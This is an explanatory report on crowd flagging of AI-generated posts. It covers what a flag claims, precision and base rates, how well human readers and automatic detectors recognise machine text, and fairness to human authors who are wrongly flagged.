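# Crowd Flagging of AI-Generated Content: Accuracy and Fairness to Human Authors

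## What a flag claims and how its errors are counted

Crowd flagging of AI-generated content is a form of moderation in which ordinary readers mark posts, articles or images that they believe a machine made. The website supplies a button or a tag, and staff, volunteer moderators or a ranking algorithm determine what happens to the item and its author as marks accumulate. The practice grew after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and fluent machine-written text became nearly free to produce. On the English Wikipedia, volunteer editors put a warning banner on pages that they believe contain such text. Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Contextuality and Contradictions*, collected 11,882 of these tags from October 2024 to September 2026. LinkedIn added a button labelled "Seems like AI slop" on July 30, 2026, and more than a million people pressed it within two weeks (Rogelberg,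 *Over 1 million people clicked LinkedIn's 'seems like AI slop' button*, 2026).

A flag is a reader's report that an item seems to be AI-generated. Some flags are wrong and affect people who did the writing themselves. Counting these errors requires deciding what a flag means, which is less obvious than it seems.

### What the reader is reporting

In *What is a flag for?*, Crawford and Gillespie (2014) described social media reporting buttons as a thin form of communication. In their most minimal example, the video service Vine, users reported a clip with one click and could not give a reason. They wrote that such a click conveys only "I object." Clicking an "AI" button conveys slightly more, but it can still mean at least four different complaints: that a model wrote the words, that a model supplied the ideas, that a person wrote the piece with AI help, or that the piece is bad.

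Whether a model wrote the words is a question of fact, and the text offers some evidence. Text is AI-generated if all its wording comes from a model, and AI-assisted if a person wrote it and a model then edited or polished it. The origin of the ideas is much harder to tell from the text, because a person can put a chatbot's argument into their own words, and a chatbot can turn a reporter's notes into prose. An explainer from the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre in Oxford, leaves open whether authorship lies in doing the reporting or in editing the piece. It cites a survey in six countries in which a third of respondents were comfortable with AI writing the text of an article.

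Writers use AI to different degrees, and sites differ in how much they allow. Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, bars both AI-edited and AI-generated comments, while LinkedIn accepts AI help with the writing if the perspective is the member's own, according to TechRadar's *LinkedIn is finally set to crack down on AI slop*. A reader could flag the same AI-polished comment on both sites and be right about the AI use each time, but the comment would break the rules only on Hacker News.

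"Bad" is the least precise complaint. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025), Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues had three professional copy-editors judge the same 45 news articles and 10 short answers as slop or not slop. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, and the three pairs of editors scored −0.12, 0.01 and 0.11. Kappa tends to be low when one verdict is much rarer than the other, but a measure that allows for this gave only 0.07 to 0.21. The editors disagreed on the overall label even though they agreed fairly well on which passages of the articles were at fault, with 64% to 80% of what one highlighted overlapping with what another did. Shaib and colleagues also note that human writing can read as slop and that plenty of AI writing does not.

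Some flag buttons cover both origin and quality. TechSpot's *People have clicked the "Seems like AI slop" button on LinkedIn* (2026) describes LinkedIn's button as covering posts that members believe are AI-generated as well as posts that look like low-effort automated content. Social Media Today quotes a LinkedIn product lead giving the company's definition of slop as content that may be polished in presentation "but lacks substance". By that definition, flagging a hollow post is correct even if a person wrote it unaided. But an author told that the post looked AI-generated would be equally justified in calling the flag a false accusation.

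Readers confuse AI authorship with poor writing even when there is no flag button. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of marketplace reviews, found that book reviewers now use "AI-generated" as a general criticism of formulaic writing. Only two reviews applied the term to books older than ChatGPT, but ChatGPT could not have written those books. Morgenstern and colleagues also surveyed 74 school and university students in Vermont, who tended to give neutrality and lack of feeling as signs of AI, whereas Wikipedia's editors gave enthusiasm and a promotional tone. Morgenstern and colleagues infer that people often flag writing because it does not suit its setting, since friends should sound invested and encyclopedias should not. Readers who flag for this reason are noticing a real mismatch, but a human author can miss the expected tone as easily as a model can.

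Error rates make sense only if every flag is taken to make the same claim. The natural choice is the claim that AI produced the wording, because an experimenter can know in advance whether it is true. That is rarely possible for claims about a text's ideas or quality.

### Counting the errors

Suppose a forum receives 1,000 posts, 100 written by AI and 900 by people. Readers flag 80% of the AI posts and wrongly flag 5% of the human ones.

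| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-made | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Human-made | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The true-positive rate is the share of AI-made items that readers correctly call AI, which is 80 of 100 in this table. The false-positive rate is the share of human-made items that they wrongly call AI, here 45 of 900, or 5%. The base rate is the share of all items that are AI-made, here 10%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are AI-made, here 80 of 125, or 64%.

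Bayes' rule gives precision from the other three:

precision = (true-positive rate × base rate) ÷ (true-positive rate × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

The top line is the share of all posts that readers flag correctly, and the bottom line adds the share they flag by mistake. The rule is shorter in odds form. A flag multiplies the odds that a post is AI-made by the true-positive rate divided by the false-positive rate, which here is 80 ÷ 5 = 16. The odds were 1 to 9 before the flag and are 16 to 9 after it, which is again a probability of 64%.

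If the same readers judge posts on a forum where AI wrote only 10 posts in 1,000, they catch 8 of them and wrongly flag about 50 of the 990 human posts, so precision falls to about 14%. The readers are as good at telling AI posts from human ones as before, and the number of wrongly flagged posts rises only from 45 to 50. Precision falls mainly because there are far fewer AI posts to catch.

The false-positive rate is the chance that an honest author's post will be flagged, which is 5% on both forums. A moderator looking at a flagged post needs to know the precision, the chance that the flag is right. It is an easy and serious mistake to read the 5% as meaning that only one flag in twenty is wrong, because the actual share is 36% on the forum with 100 AI posts and 86% on the forum with 10. For 90% of flags to be right while readers still catch 80% of AI posts, the false-positive rate would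 have to drop to about 1% on the first forum and below 0.1% on the second.

Small error rates also add up over many posts. If each post had an independent 5% risk of a false flag, someone who published 20 posts would have a 64% chance of at least one. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, since a style that looks suspicious once will look suspicious again, so the same number of false flags would fall on fewer people, each flagged more often.

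The example treats a site's readers as a single judge, but on real sites each reader decides separately whether to flag a post. If 2,000 people read a human-written post and each has a 1 in 200 chance of wrongly flagging it, the post collects ten flags on average. Whether it counts as "flagged" depends on how many flags the site requires, so the error rates depend on both the readers and that threshold.

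They are also hard to observe. Experimenters can measure true-positive and false-positive rates because they know who wrote each text, but nobody knows this on a live site. Morgenstern and colleagues explicitly make no claim about how many of Wikipedia's 11,882 tags were right, so anyone who wants to know the precision of live flags has to calculate it, which requires a base rate.

### How much machine-made text there is to catch

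Researchers estimate base rates by running detectors, software that estimates from the text alone whether AI wrote it, over large collections of posts. In *Machines in the Crowd?*, La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025) scored comments posted in 51 Reddit communities between 2022 and 2024. They counted a comment as machine-written only when the detector, Fast-DetectGPT, gave it a probability of 0.99 or higher. Monthly shares of machine-written comments were mostly small, peaking at 1.28% in r/politics, 6.33% in r/askscience and 8.46% in r/teenagers.

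More recent figures come from Pangram, which sells a detector. Its browser extension scans posts as people scroll past them. Users who opted in shared results for 1,002,627 unique posts of at least 50 words, according to PPC Land's *LinkedIn carries 62% of flagged AI content, Pangram data shows*. The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop* gives the share that Pangram scored as fully AI-generated between April and June 2026. The table pairs each share with the precision that the readers in the worked example, with their rates of 80% and 5%, would reach at that share.

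| Platform | AI share, 50–250 words | Precision of flags | AI share, over 250 words | Precision of flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 30% | 87% | 41% | 92% |
| Medium | 28% | 86% | 31% | 88% |
| X | 9% | 61% | 29% | 87% |
| Substack | 12% | 69% | 10% | 64% |
| Reddit | 3% | 33% | 13% | 71% |

Flags from the same readers would be right nine times in ten on long LinkedIn posts and one time in three on short Reddit posts. On Reddit replies, 98% of which Pangram scored as human-written, at most a quarter would be right.

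Detector errors affect all these shares. La Cava and colleagues report that lowering their threshold from 0.99 to 0.95 doubles the estimate. They scored only texts of at least 250 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), which left 9 million of 38 million comments and excluded the short replies that make up most of a forum. Their highest figure, for r/teenagers, is also the least reliable, because the detector flagged posts there as machine-written even before ChatGPT existed. Those posts had little punctuation and much repetition. La Cava and colleagues attribute this to cruder text generators, but teenagers' ordinary writing style would explain it just as well. Another Reddit study, *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026), found that the same detector could reliably recognise only one model, GPT-4o, in comments, which suggests that it also misses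 a good deal of machine text.

Pangram's sample has a different problem, because it includes only people who chose to install the extension. Max Spero, the company's chief executive, told 404 Media for *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests* that these users probably block or mute AI posters, so the true share is higher. The bias could as easily run the other way, if the people who install a detector already have feeds full of AI posts.

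If someone knows a detector's error rates, they can correct for them:

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) ÷ (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

In the first worked example the flagged share is 12.5%, and (12.5 − 5) ÷ (80 − 5) gives the correct 10%. If an analyst assumes the false-positive rate is 2% when it is really 5%, the estimate for that forum rises to 13.5%, which is tolerable. For the forum where AI wrote 1% of posts, the same mistake gives an estimate of 4.8%, nearly five times the true share. Base rates are least certain where AI text is rare, which is also where precision depends on them most.

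Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, applied a much fuller version of this correction to 5.1 million web pages. They measured the detectors' hit rates on texts of known authorship and their false alarms largely on pages archived before 2022, when almost nothing on the web came from a language model. They estimate that 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. Web pages differ from forum posts, but the check on old text also works in other settings. Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, applied it to LinkedIn and found that posts from 2025–26 scored far higher than posts from 2012–2022, so their detector is at least responding to something that changed. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* used one of the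 same detectors as Visokay and colleagues, on English pages only. It found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of pages from July 2026 and on about 2% of pages from five years earlier, though most of that 2% is probably false alarms.

### Tests of fairness

A site can use precision to judge how far to trust its flags. Four other tests help assess whether flagging is fair to people who write their own work.

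The overall false-positive rate must be low, and how low depends on the volume of posts. On a site with 100,000 human-written posts a day, a rate of 5% means 5,000 wrongly flagged posts. Pangram estimates its own detector's rate at one in 10,000, which would mean ten.

The false-positive rate must also be similar across groups of authors. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) reports that an old OpenAI detector flagged 1.9% of Reddit posts by users who were probably autistic and 1.5% of posts by others. Nobody knows which of those posts AI wrote, so the gap may not reflect a difference in false positives. Groups can also be compared by precision, the share of flagged posts that AI wrote. If readers catch 80% of AI posts and wrongly flag 5% of human posts in two groups, but one group uses AI for 10% of its posts and the other for 1%, then precision is 64% in the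 first group and 14% in the second. Unless readers judge perfectly, groups that use AI at different rates cannot have both equal error rates and equal precision. The false-positive rate is the better test of fairness to authors because it measures the risk that an honest member of each group will be wrongly flagged.

The penalty should be proportionate to the evidence. A flag that is right 64% of the time gives a moderator good reason to look again, but it is weak grounds for a ban. Alexios Mantzarlis, co-founder of Indicator, a publication that covers digital deception, made a similar distinction about detectors. He told the Reuters Institute that Pangram was probably solid at scale but that he was "extremely worried" about its use in individual cases. His worry is justified because an analyst can correct a total for the expected number of errors, but can't correct one person's case that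 way.

Finally, an appeal form alone doesn't give the author a real chance to answer. Someone also has to tell the author what the complaint is, and it has to be one that evidence could rebut. A document's edit history can help show who typed the words, but it is little use against the charge that a chatbot supplied the argument and no use against the charge that the text is "slop".

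## How well individual readers recognise AI-written text

The readers in the worked example caught 80% of AI posts and wrongly flagged 5% of human ones. A few real readers do better, but most do far worse, and flags from both groups look the same.

### Nine readers and 300 articles

The best evidence that some people can reliably recognise AI-written text comes from a small, careful experiment. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired nine freelancers to read non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words and decide whether a person or a model wrote each one. The 150 human-written articles came from eight American publications, including the *New York Times*, *National Geographic* and the Associated Press. For each of these, a model wrote its own version from the headline, subtitle, publication and target length.

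The articles came in five batches, each with 30 human and 30 AI articles in random order and without headlines. GPT-4o wrote the AI articles for one batch, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote them for another. For a third, GPT-4o wrote the AI articles and then paraphrased them sentence by sentence. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-pro wrote the AI articles for the last two batches. For the final batch, it was also given a guide to the giveaways that readers had named and told to avoid them. Readers gave a verdict, a confidence rating from 1 to 5 and a paragraph of reasons for every article. They judged 8 to 12 articles an hour.

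Four of the nine readers hardly used AI or used it only for things other than writing. On the GPT-4o batch, they flagged 56.7% of the AI articles and 51.7% of the human ones, with an average confidence of 4.03. The other five, who often wrote or edited with AI, flagged 92.7% of the AI articles and 4.0% of the human ones, with only slightly higher average confidence, at 4.39. (The two false-positive rates are given as 52.5% and 3.3% in the paper's text.) By Bayes' rule, a flag from one of the first four multiplies the odds that an article is AI-made by only 1.1, compared with about 23 for a flag from one of the other five.

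The figure of 23 is too favourable to the experts, because Russell and colleagues chose them partly by their scores on that same batch. One of the original five recruits did almost perfectly, so the researchers looked for similar people: native speakers with a background in writing or editing who frequently used AI and had edited its output. Ten took a trial of five especially hard articles. Five passed, and four of those got at least 54 of the 60 articles in the batch right. Experience with AI writing probably helps, but six of the ten people who had it did not qualify.

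The other four batches are a fairer test. In those, the five experts flagged an average of 85.5% of the AI-written texts and 6.2% of the human-written ones. On a forum where AI writes 10% of the posts, about 61% of the posts flagged by such readers would be AI-written. For the four non-experts, the figure would be 11%, barely better than picking posts at random.

The experts also differed in ways the averages don't show. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of AI articles a reader caught, followed by the percentage of human articles that reader wrongly flagged.

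| Expert | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-pro | o1-pro, avoiding giveaways |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97 / 3 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 97 / 7 | 90 / 23 |
| 2 | 97 / 0 | 80 / 30 | 87 / 10 | 90 / 10 | 87 / 10 |
| 3 | 87 / 7 | 100 / 0 | 93 / 0 | 17 / 0 | 0 / 3 |
| 4 | 90 / 7 | 97 / 13 | 100 / 10 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| 5 | 93 / 0 | 93 / 7 | 93 / 0 | 93 / 0 | 93 / 0 |
| Majority | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 97 / 0 | 100 / 0 |

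Expert 3 caught every Claude article, then only 16.7% of the o1-pro articles, and then none of the 30 that o1-pro wrote with the guide. Expert 2 wrongly flagged none of the human articles in the GPT-4o batch, but nine of the 30 (30%) in the Claude batch. The human articles came from the same publications throughout, so the writing is unlikely to have changed much. One possible explanation is that a reader who stops finding the familiar signs begins to suspect ordinary prose.

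The majority of the five experts misjudged one article out of 300, an o1-pro piece about the search for a hidden planet that they took to be human-written. They never flagged a human article, but with only 150 human articles tested, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 2%, which would matter on a busy site. The majority did so well largely because the experts relied on different clues and so made different mistakes, which pooling depends on. Pangram's detector did about equally well.

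All the human articles were professional work that editors had checked, so the result may not carry over to amateur posts, though it is hard to say whether those would be easier or harder to judge. In a pilot with stories from a Reddit writing forum, the four non-experts caught 62.5% of the AI stories, slightly more than with articles. Russell and colleagues attribute this to superficial differences, since Reddit authors abbreviated, typed in capitals and wrote crudely, and nobody had told the model to do the same. Typos and slang can help a reader recognise human writing, but a forum post is usually shorter than these articles, and a model can imitate slang if asked. The experiment also did not test AI-assisted text, since a model wrote every AI article entirely.

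### Readers who were not chosen for their skill

Most experiments recruit whoever is available, and their results look more like those of the four non-experts. Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 experiments on text, images and voices from 2025 and 2026. Of 24 accuracy estimates for text, only two were clearly above 50%. In one, Hungarian readers judged the authorship of stories correctly 66% of the time. In the other, 21 women held written conversations, and those who knew beforehand that their partner might be a chatbot were right 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who did not know. This comparison involved very few people, but it suggests that accuracy depends heavily on whether readers have considered that they might be reading AI-written text.

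A result "not clearly above 50%" does not necessarily mean that the judges did poorly. Ramos calculated the margins of error from the number of judges, however many texts each one judged, so an experiment with two judges could not be clearly above 50% whatever they scored. Two raters of applications to a physiotherapy programme identified AI-written statements with 97% and 99% accuracy, and two expert poets both picked out an AI poem, but neither result counts among the two clearly above 50%. Across the personal statements, manuscripts and essays in the review, accuracy averaged 58%. These results suggest that typical judges do slightly better than chance and a minority do much better.

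Social media posts are closer to what people flag. In *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) had 250 online workers sort human from AI-written tweets about divisive subjects such as Brexit and abortion. The workers were right 61.2% of the time when the AI tweets came from the standard GPT-4o, and 53.9% after the researchers fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on 2,000 ordinary tweets. Standard GPT-4o wrote long tweets with too many emojis and hashtags, and fine-tuning mostly corrected this. Fine-tuning cost between 3 cents and $26 per model. If the workers were equally accurate on human and AI tweets, then on a forum where 10% of posts are AI-written, 15% of their flags would be right if the AI posts came from the standard model and 11% if they came from the fine-tuned one.

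Whole discussions are not much easier to recognise. Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025), in *The Collective Turing Test*, showed people a Reddit post with two sets of replies side by side, one real and one written by a model. The 203 participants who passed the attention checks picked the real discussion 61% of the time. Their accuracy was 66% against GPT-4o but only 56% against Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, although the researchers told both models only to behave like Reddit users. These figures probably overstate what a reader can do on a real site, because one of the two discussions in the test was always human, whereas someone reading a thread has nothing to compare it with.

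Accuracy can even fall below 50%. In an older experiment, reported in *Human Perception of LLM-generated Text Content in Social Media Environments* (Radivojevic, Chou and colleagues, 2024), 1,095 people marked the replies in discussion threads that they thought came from bots, and were right 42% of the time. Bots wrote about 85% of the replies in the collection the threads came from, and participants tended to assume that replies were human, so most of their mistakes were bots they took for people. The same habit would have produced a high score on a forum where nearly everyone is human. The human replies were also unusual, because the people who wrote them were playing assigned characters, like the bots.

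*Can Humans Detect AI?* (Tabach, 2026) tested something closer to AI-assisted writing. Twenty-one people wrote short opinion pieces about remote work with access to a chatbot, and a notice warned 12 of them that an AI detector would scan their work. Then 251 judges read 1,999 pairs of pieces, one by a warned writer and one by an unwarned one, and chose the piece "written by a human". They chose the warned writer's piece 54.13% of the time. The judges did not know that both writers had the chatbot. Most writers in both groups had pasted in its text almost word for word, so most pairs had no right answer and the experiment measured only which text looked more human.

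Tabach calculates that chance would produce such a result about once in 4,000 times. But this assumes the 1,999 choices were independent, and they concern only 41 pieces of writing. With so few writers, ordinary differences between the two groups could account for four percentage points. One warned writer never used the chatbot, and judges chose that person's two pieces 72% and 76% of the time. Without this writer, the overall figure drops to about 52%. Those two pieces are also the closest the experiment comes to a real test of recognition, and they suggest that judges can often tell unaided writing from chatbot text but fail to recognise it about one time in four.

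The judges saw the first 150 words of each piece, and in 76% of cases they never opened the rest. The quickest quarter of their choices, made in under 10.6 seconds, split almost evenly. Someone scrolling through a feed probably reads more like these judges than like Russell and colleagues' freelancers, who spent at least five minutes on each article and had to explain their answers in writing.

### Which cues help and which mislead

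In the study by Russell and colleagues, experts and non-experts often looked at the same features of a text but drew different conclusions. Vocabulary is the clearest example, and 53.1% of the experts' explanations mentioned it. Experts knew particular words that models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial". Non-experts treated any "fancy" or uncommon word as a sign of AI, which is a poor rule for articles by professional writers. Non-experts also thought people were more likely than AI to write grammatically, but the human articles contained more small mistakes. They also attributed neutral writing to AI, which led to many false positives because news reports are supposed to be neutral.

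The experts' next most common clue was sentence patterns, which they mentioned in 35.9% of explanations. They noticed constructions like "not only … but also" and examples that always came in threes. They also noticed tidy, optimistic endings and quotations in which every source spoke in the same voice. Nearly all of them missed some other strong clues. For example, about two-thirds of the GPT-4o and Claude articles mentioned somebody called Emily or Sarah, but only one expert noticed the names.

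Even good cues can fail. People also use the words that models overuse, and 31% of the explanations behind the experts' false positives mentioned vocabulary, typically because a human author had written "delve" or "crucial". Some cues also don't carry over from one model to another. Expert 2, who relied heavily on vocabulary and had never used Claude, did not know which words Claude tends to use and caught fewer of its articles. Expert 3 took contractions and slang as proof of a human author, which worked until o1-pro began to use them.

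Rules for spotting AI text can be unstable, and the dash is an example. Russell and colleagues' experts associated dashes with human writers and thought that AI avoided them. The Vermont students whom Morgenstern and colleagues surveyed in 2026 named the em dash as a sign of AI, and it was one of the few signs on which they rarely contradicted one another. *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026) reports a small test with literary translations, in which readers who relied on popular beliefs about AI, including the one about em dashes, did no better than chance. Another of these beliefs was that AI avoids swearing, which also appears in the guide that Russell and colleagues compiled from their experts' advice. That advice may have been good for magazine articles, but whether a translation contains swearing depends largely on the original text.

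The translation test also suggests that specific evidence is more reliable than impressions of voice and emotional tone. Readers who guessed correctly were more likely to point to details such as confusing scene breaks or phrases that read like a dictionary translation. Those who guessed wrongly were more likely to cite voice and tone, and some of them called the human translation "flat" and "mechanical". With only 30 guesses, this is a hint at most, but it fits the earlier finding that people flag writing that doesn't suit its setting, because judgements about tone depend largely on what the reader expected.

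According to *LLM or Human?* (2026), which summarises earlier experiments, readers tend to take personal pronouns as a sign of a human author, a plausible but unreliable cue. Students in the Vermont survey named both errors and a lack of errors as signs of AI, and both flowery and plain language. One student described AI writing as both extremely formal in its grammar and full of grammatical errors.

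Bouleimen and colleagues analysed the cues named by the 58 of 203 participants who got at least 80% of their answers right. These people mostly mentioned tone, especially a lack of humour or sarcasm, and excessive formality. But participants judged only about six discussions each, so many of the high scores could be luck. If all 203 had the same 61% chance of being right each time, around 50 would still have scored that well. The cues the high scorers named are therefore not much better as evidence of how to recognise AI text than anybody else's.

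### Confidence and feedback

Over 90% of the Vermont students felt they could at least sometimes tell when AI had written something. This confidence is a problem for flagging, because people who feel sure are presumably more likely to flag text. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) measured how well confidence tracks accuracy. They showed 254 Czech speakers, mostly university graduates, 17 pairs of passages of about 100 words each. In each pair, one passage was the original continuation of a real text and the other was GPT-4o's. Half the participants learned after each pair whether they were right, and the others found out only at the end.

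Readers without feedback were right 55.4% of the time. The more confident they were, the worse they did, and at the highest confidence level they were wrong more often than right. Several were wrong consistently, which suggests that they had adopted a false rule. They tended to assume that the passage they found easier to read was the human one, and to expect AI text to be stiff and static. Tabach's judges showed the opposite pattern, with the more confident ones slightly more likely to choose the warned writer's piece, but most of those pairs had no right answer.

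With feedback, accuracy rose to 65.1%, and each additional pair raised the odds of a correct answer by about 5%. These participants were no more confident on average, but at the highest confidence levels they were now usually right. Milička and colleagues never told anyone what to look for, so participants must have replaced bad rules with better ones by themselves. Earlier training had smaller effects. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* cites work in which instruction raised accuracy on text from GPT-3, which predates ChatGPT, to only about 55%.

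Feedback may therefore be more useful than instruction, but the evidence has gaps. Milička and colleagues tested only one model and did not check whether the skill lasted or carried over to other models. Their participants also saw the two passages side by side, which makes the task easier. Participants who used AI more often were no better at spotting its text, which seems to conflict with Russell and colleagues' result. The likely reason is that Milička and colleagues asked about AI use of any kind, whereas Russell and colleagues' experts used it to write or edit. One of Russell and colleagues' four non-experts, who worked in finance and operations, used AI every day and still did badly.

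Like the group without feedback, readers on a real site are not told whether their flags were right. If a post disappears after several flags, each flagger will see that as confirmation.

### Longer texts and newer models

The experiments don't show that longer texts are much easier for untrained readers to judge. Bouleimen and colleagues expected accuracy to improve with longer discussions but found no clear effect. Accuracy was best at eight comments and fell close to chance at 16, perhaps because people lost concentration. In one of the experiments that Ramos reviewed, 20 experienced oral surgeons read full manuscripts of about 2,500 words from their own field and identified the author correctly only 54% of the time. Russell and colleagues' experts read texts averaging between 600 and 800 words, and no experiment has established how they would do on a 50-word post. Comparing the studies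 can't isolate the effect of length, because the readers, the effort and the type of text also differ.

It is also uncertain whether readers can keep up with better models. The task was harder with o1-pro, and the experts' average confidence fell from 4.48 on the paraphrased articles to 4.21. When o1-pro also had the guide to giveaways, they gave their lowest confidence rating to 15.1% of the articles. Yet four of the five still caught between 87% and 100% of the AI articles in both batches. The decline in the group's average detection rate came almost entirely from Expert 3, who kept using a rule that no longer worked. Skilled readers may lose the ability suddenly and one at a time, and without feedback they can't tell that they have lost it.

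Less skilled readers have trouble recognising text from even modest models. *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) collected 2,318 judgements of news texts from 1,054 people. They could not reliably distinguish the human texts from those of any of six models, including small open ones, so better models can hardly make such readers much less accurate.

It is still unclear how well experts recognise text from newer models, because research on readers lags behind model releases. Milička and colleagues, for example, generated their passages in June 2024 and tested readers on them in early 2025. Newer models have since replaced GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro, so the 1-in-300 error rate describes how well five skilled people recognised the AI writing of late 2024.

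## What automatic detectors add to a reader's judgement

Most readers do little better than chance at recognising AI text, and Fortune (2025) says institutions turn to detectors because skilled readers are scarce. Anyone who suspects a post can also paste it into a website and get a score. On long texts written entirely by a human or entirely by AI, the best detectors make far fewer mistakes than ordinary readers. They are less reliable on short comments and on human writing that a model has edited, and their scores are easy to misread.

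### Scoring how predictable the words are

The simplest detection method needs no examples of AI text. A language model writes by giving a probability to every possible next token and picking one, usually a likely one. A detector can run a text through such a model, note how probable each token was given the tokens before it, and average the logarithms of those probabilities. AI text tends to have a higher average than human text, because people choose unlikely words more often. The detector labels a text as AI-generated if its average exceeds a threshold.

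A later version, Binoculars, scores a text with two related models and compares the results, which corrects for subjects that make any text hard to predict. Another, Fast-DetectGPT, which La Cava and colleagues used on Reddit, compares the text's words with those a model would typically have chosen at the same points.

All these scores are averages, and an average over a few words is erratic. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, worked out what happens when a developer sets the threshold on long texts and a user applies it to short ones:

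actual false-positive rate = 1 − Φ(z × √(n ÷ n₀))

Here n₀ is the text length at which the developer set the threshold, n is the length of the text being checked, z is the number of standard deviations by which the threshold exceeds the average for human texts (2.33 for a 1% rate), and Φ gives the share of a normal distribution below a value. A threshold that wrongly flags 1% of human texts at 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, wrongly flags 5% at 100 tokens and 12% at 50.

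The formula assumes that the average human score is the same at every length, which is true of Binoculars. When Janga and Zhan set the Binoculars threshold to flag 5% of human passages at 200 tokens, it flagged 29.4% of them at 10 tokens. With the plain average, human scores were lower on short passages, probably because the model had little context for guessing the opening words, so the same procedure flagged only 1% of human passages at 10 tokens.

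Resetting the threshold for each passage length controls the false-positive rate, but short passages still contain little evidence. At a 5% false-positive target, Binoculars caught 59% of AI passages at 200 tokens and 10.5% at 10 tokens. The plain average caught 3.7% at 10 tokens, which is no better than flagging at random. The false-positive rate also depends on the type of text. At 50 tokens, a single threshold for the plain average flagged 13.2% of human passages from Wikipedia and 0.8% of those from a news collection.

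### Training a classifier on labelled text

Commercial detectors such as Pangram and GPTZero learn to distinguish AI text from human text by training on examples. Emi and Spero (2024), in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, describe two steps that they consider essential. First, for each human text in the training set, they have a model write a counterpart on the same subject and of similar length, so that the classifier can't rely on subject or length to identify AI text. Second, they run the trained classifier on a large collection of human writing, add the texts it wrongly flags and new AI counterparts to the training set, and train again. The second step focuses on false positives, the errors that harm authors.

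Recent versions of Pangram split a text into passages and label each one. The company trains it on human texts that models have edited to various degrees, so that it can recognise AI-assisted writing.

Independent tests support the low error rates on ordinary prose. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared three commercial detectors with an open-source one and found the commercial ones better throughout. Only Pangram could keep false positives to 0.5% or less without missing much more AI text. In July 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI tested detectors on passages that well-known writers had published before 2022 and found that the detectors rarely flagged human writing. Emi and Spero nevertheless "strongly discourage" using their classifier as the sole judge of plagiarism.

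### Asking a general model for a verdict

Anyone with a chatbot can also paste in a text and ask whether AI wrote it. Granta, the literary magazine, did this in May 2026 after readers accused a prize-nominated author of using AI, and many people mocked it for asking Claude. The author was later cleared of misconduct. Early research supported the criticism of Granta's method, since models from 2024 were poor at the task.

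*Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, December 1, 2026) found that the best current models are about as good as the detector Pangram. The researchers gave each model one document, with no web access or reference texts, and asked who had written the prose and who had come up with the ideas. The model had to list its observations with quotations, weigh them, and estimate what share of the prose and what share of the ideas AI had produced. The researchers counted a share of 0.5 or more as a verdict of AI.

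The main test used 36,427 documents from 24 public datasets of essays, news, fiction, peer reviews and other writing. The table gives the verdicts on prose. The researchers measured false positives on the 9,687 English documents they were most confident humans had written.

| Detector | Human texts wrongly flagged | Fully AI texts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram 4.1 | 0% (none) | 96.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 0.01% (one) | 97.3% |
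| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.10% | 98.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.10% | 98.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.15% | 93.4% |

One of the twelve authors, Bradley Emi, works at Pangram, and the company donated credits for the research. This connection gives little reason to doubt the finding that general models match Pangram's product, because that finding does not favor the company.

Even with no errors in 9,687 texts, Pangram's true false-positive rate could be as high as about 0.03%, or one in 3,200. The test is therefore too small to check the company's own figure of one in 24,000, reported in The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake*. On the forum where AI wrote 1% of posts, only 14% of readers' flags were right. Even at a false-positive rate of 0.03%, about 97% of a detector's flags there would be right, provided the posts resembled the documents in the test.

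The test set was also cleaner than the text on a real website. Desai and colleagues left out 2,002 supposedly human documents, including everything not in English, because they suspected that some involved machine translation. Their accuracy figures for all 11,689 human documents imply that Sol flagged roughly 5% of those left out and Pangram under 1%. Many of those flags were right if the suspicion is correct, but otherwise they were false positives that the headline rate leaves out.

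Results from one chatbot do not carry over to another. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a cheap open model, wrongly flagged about one human text in 47. On the forum with 1% AI posts, only 30% of its flags would be right. Accuracy also depends on the wording of the request. When AI had written the prose but a human had supplied the ideas, asking Sol for observations before its verdict raised its accuracy on the source of the ideas by more than ten points. Someone who just types "is this AI?" may therefore get a worse answer than the researchers did.

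Unlike Pangram, general models also give reasons, but those reasons may not have determined the verdict. In 9.5% of its explanations for fully human texts, Opus 5.5 cited a date in the text as evidence that it was written before language models existed. When the researchers changed every year in 190 dated documents to 2026, its verdicts changed no more than they did when the researchers asked again about the same text. The same models can often name the person who wrote a human text, so using them to check authenticity also puts writers' anonymity at risk.

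### Why short comments are different

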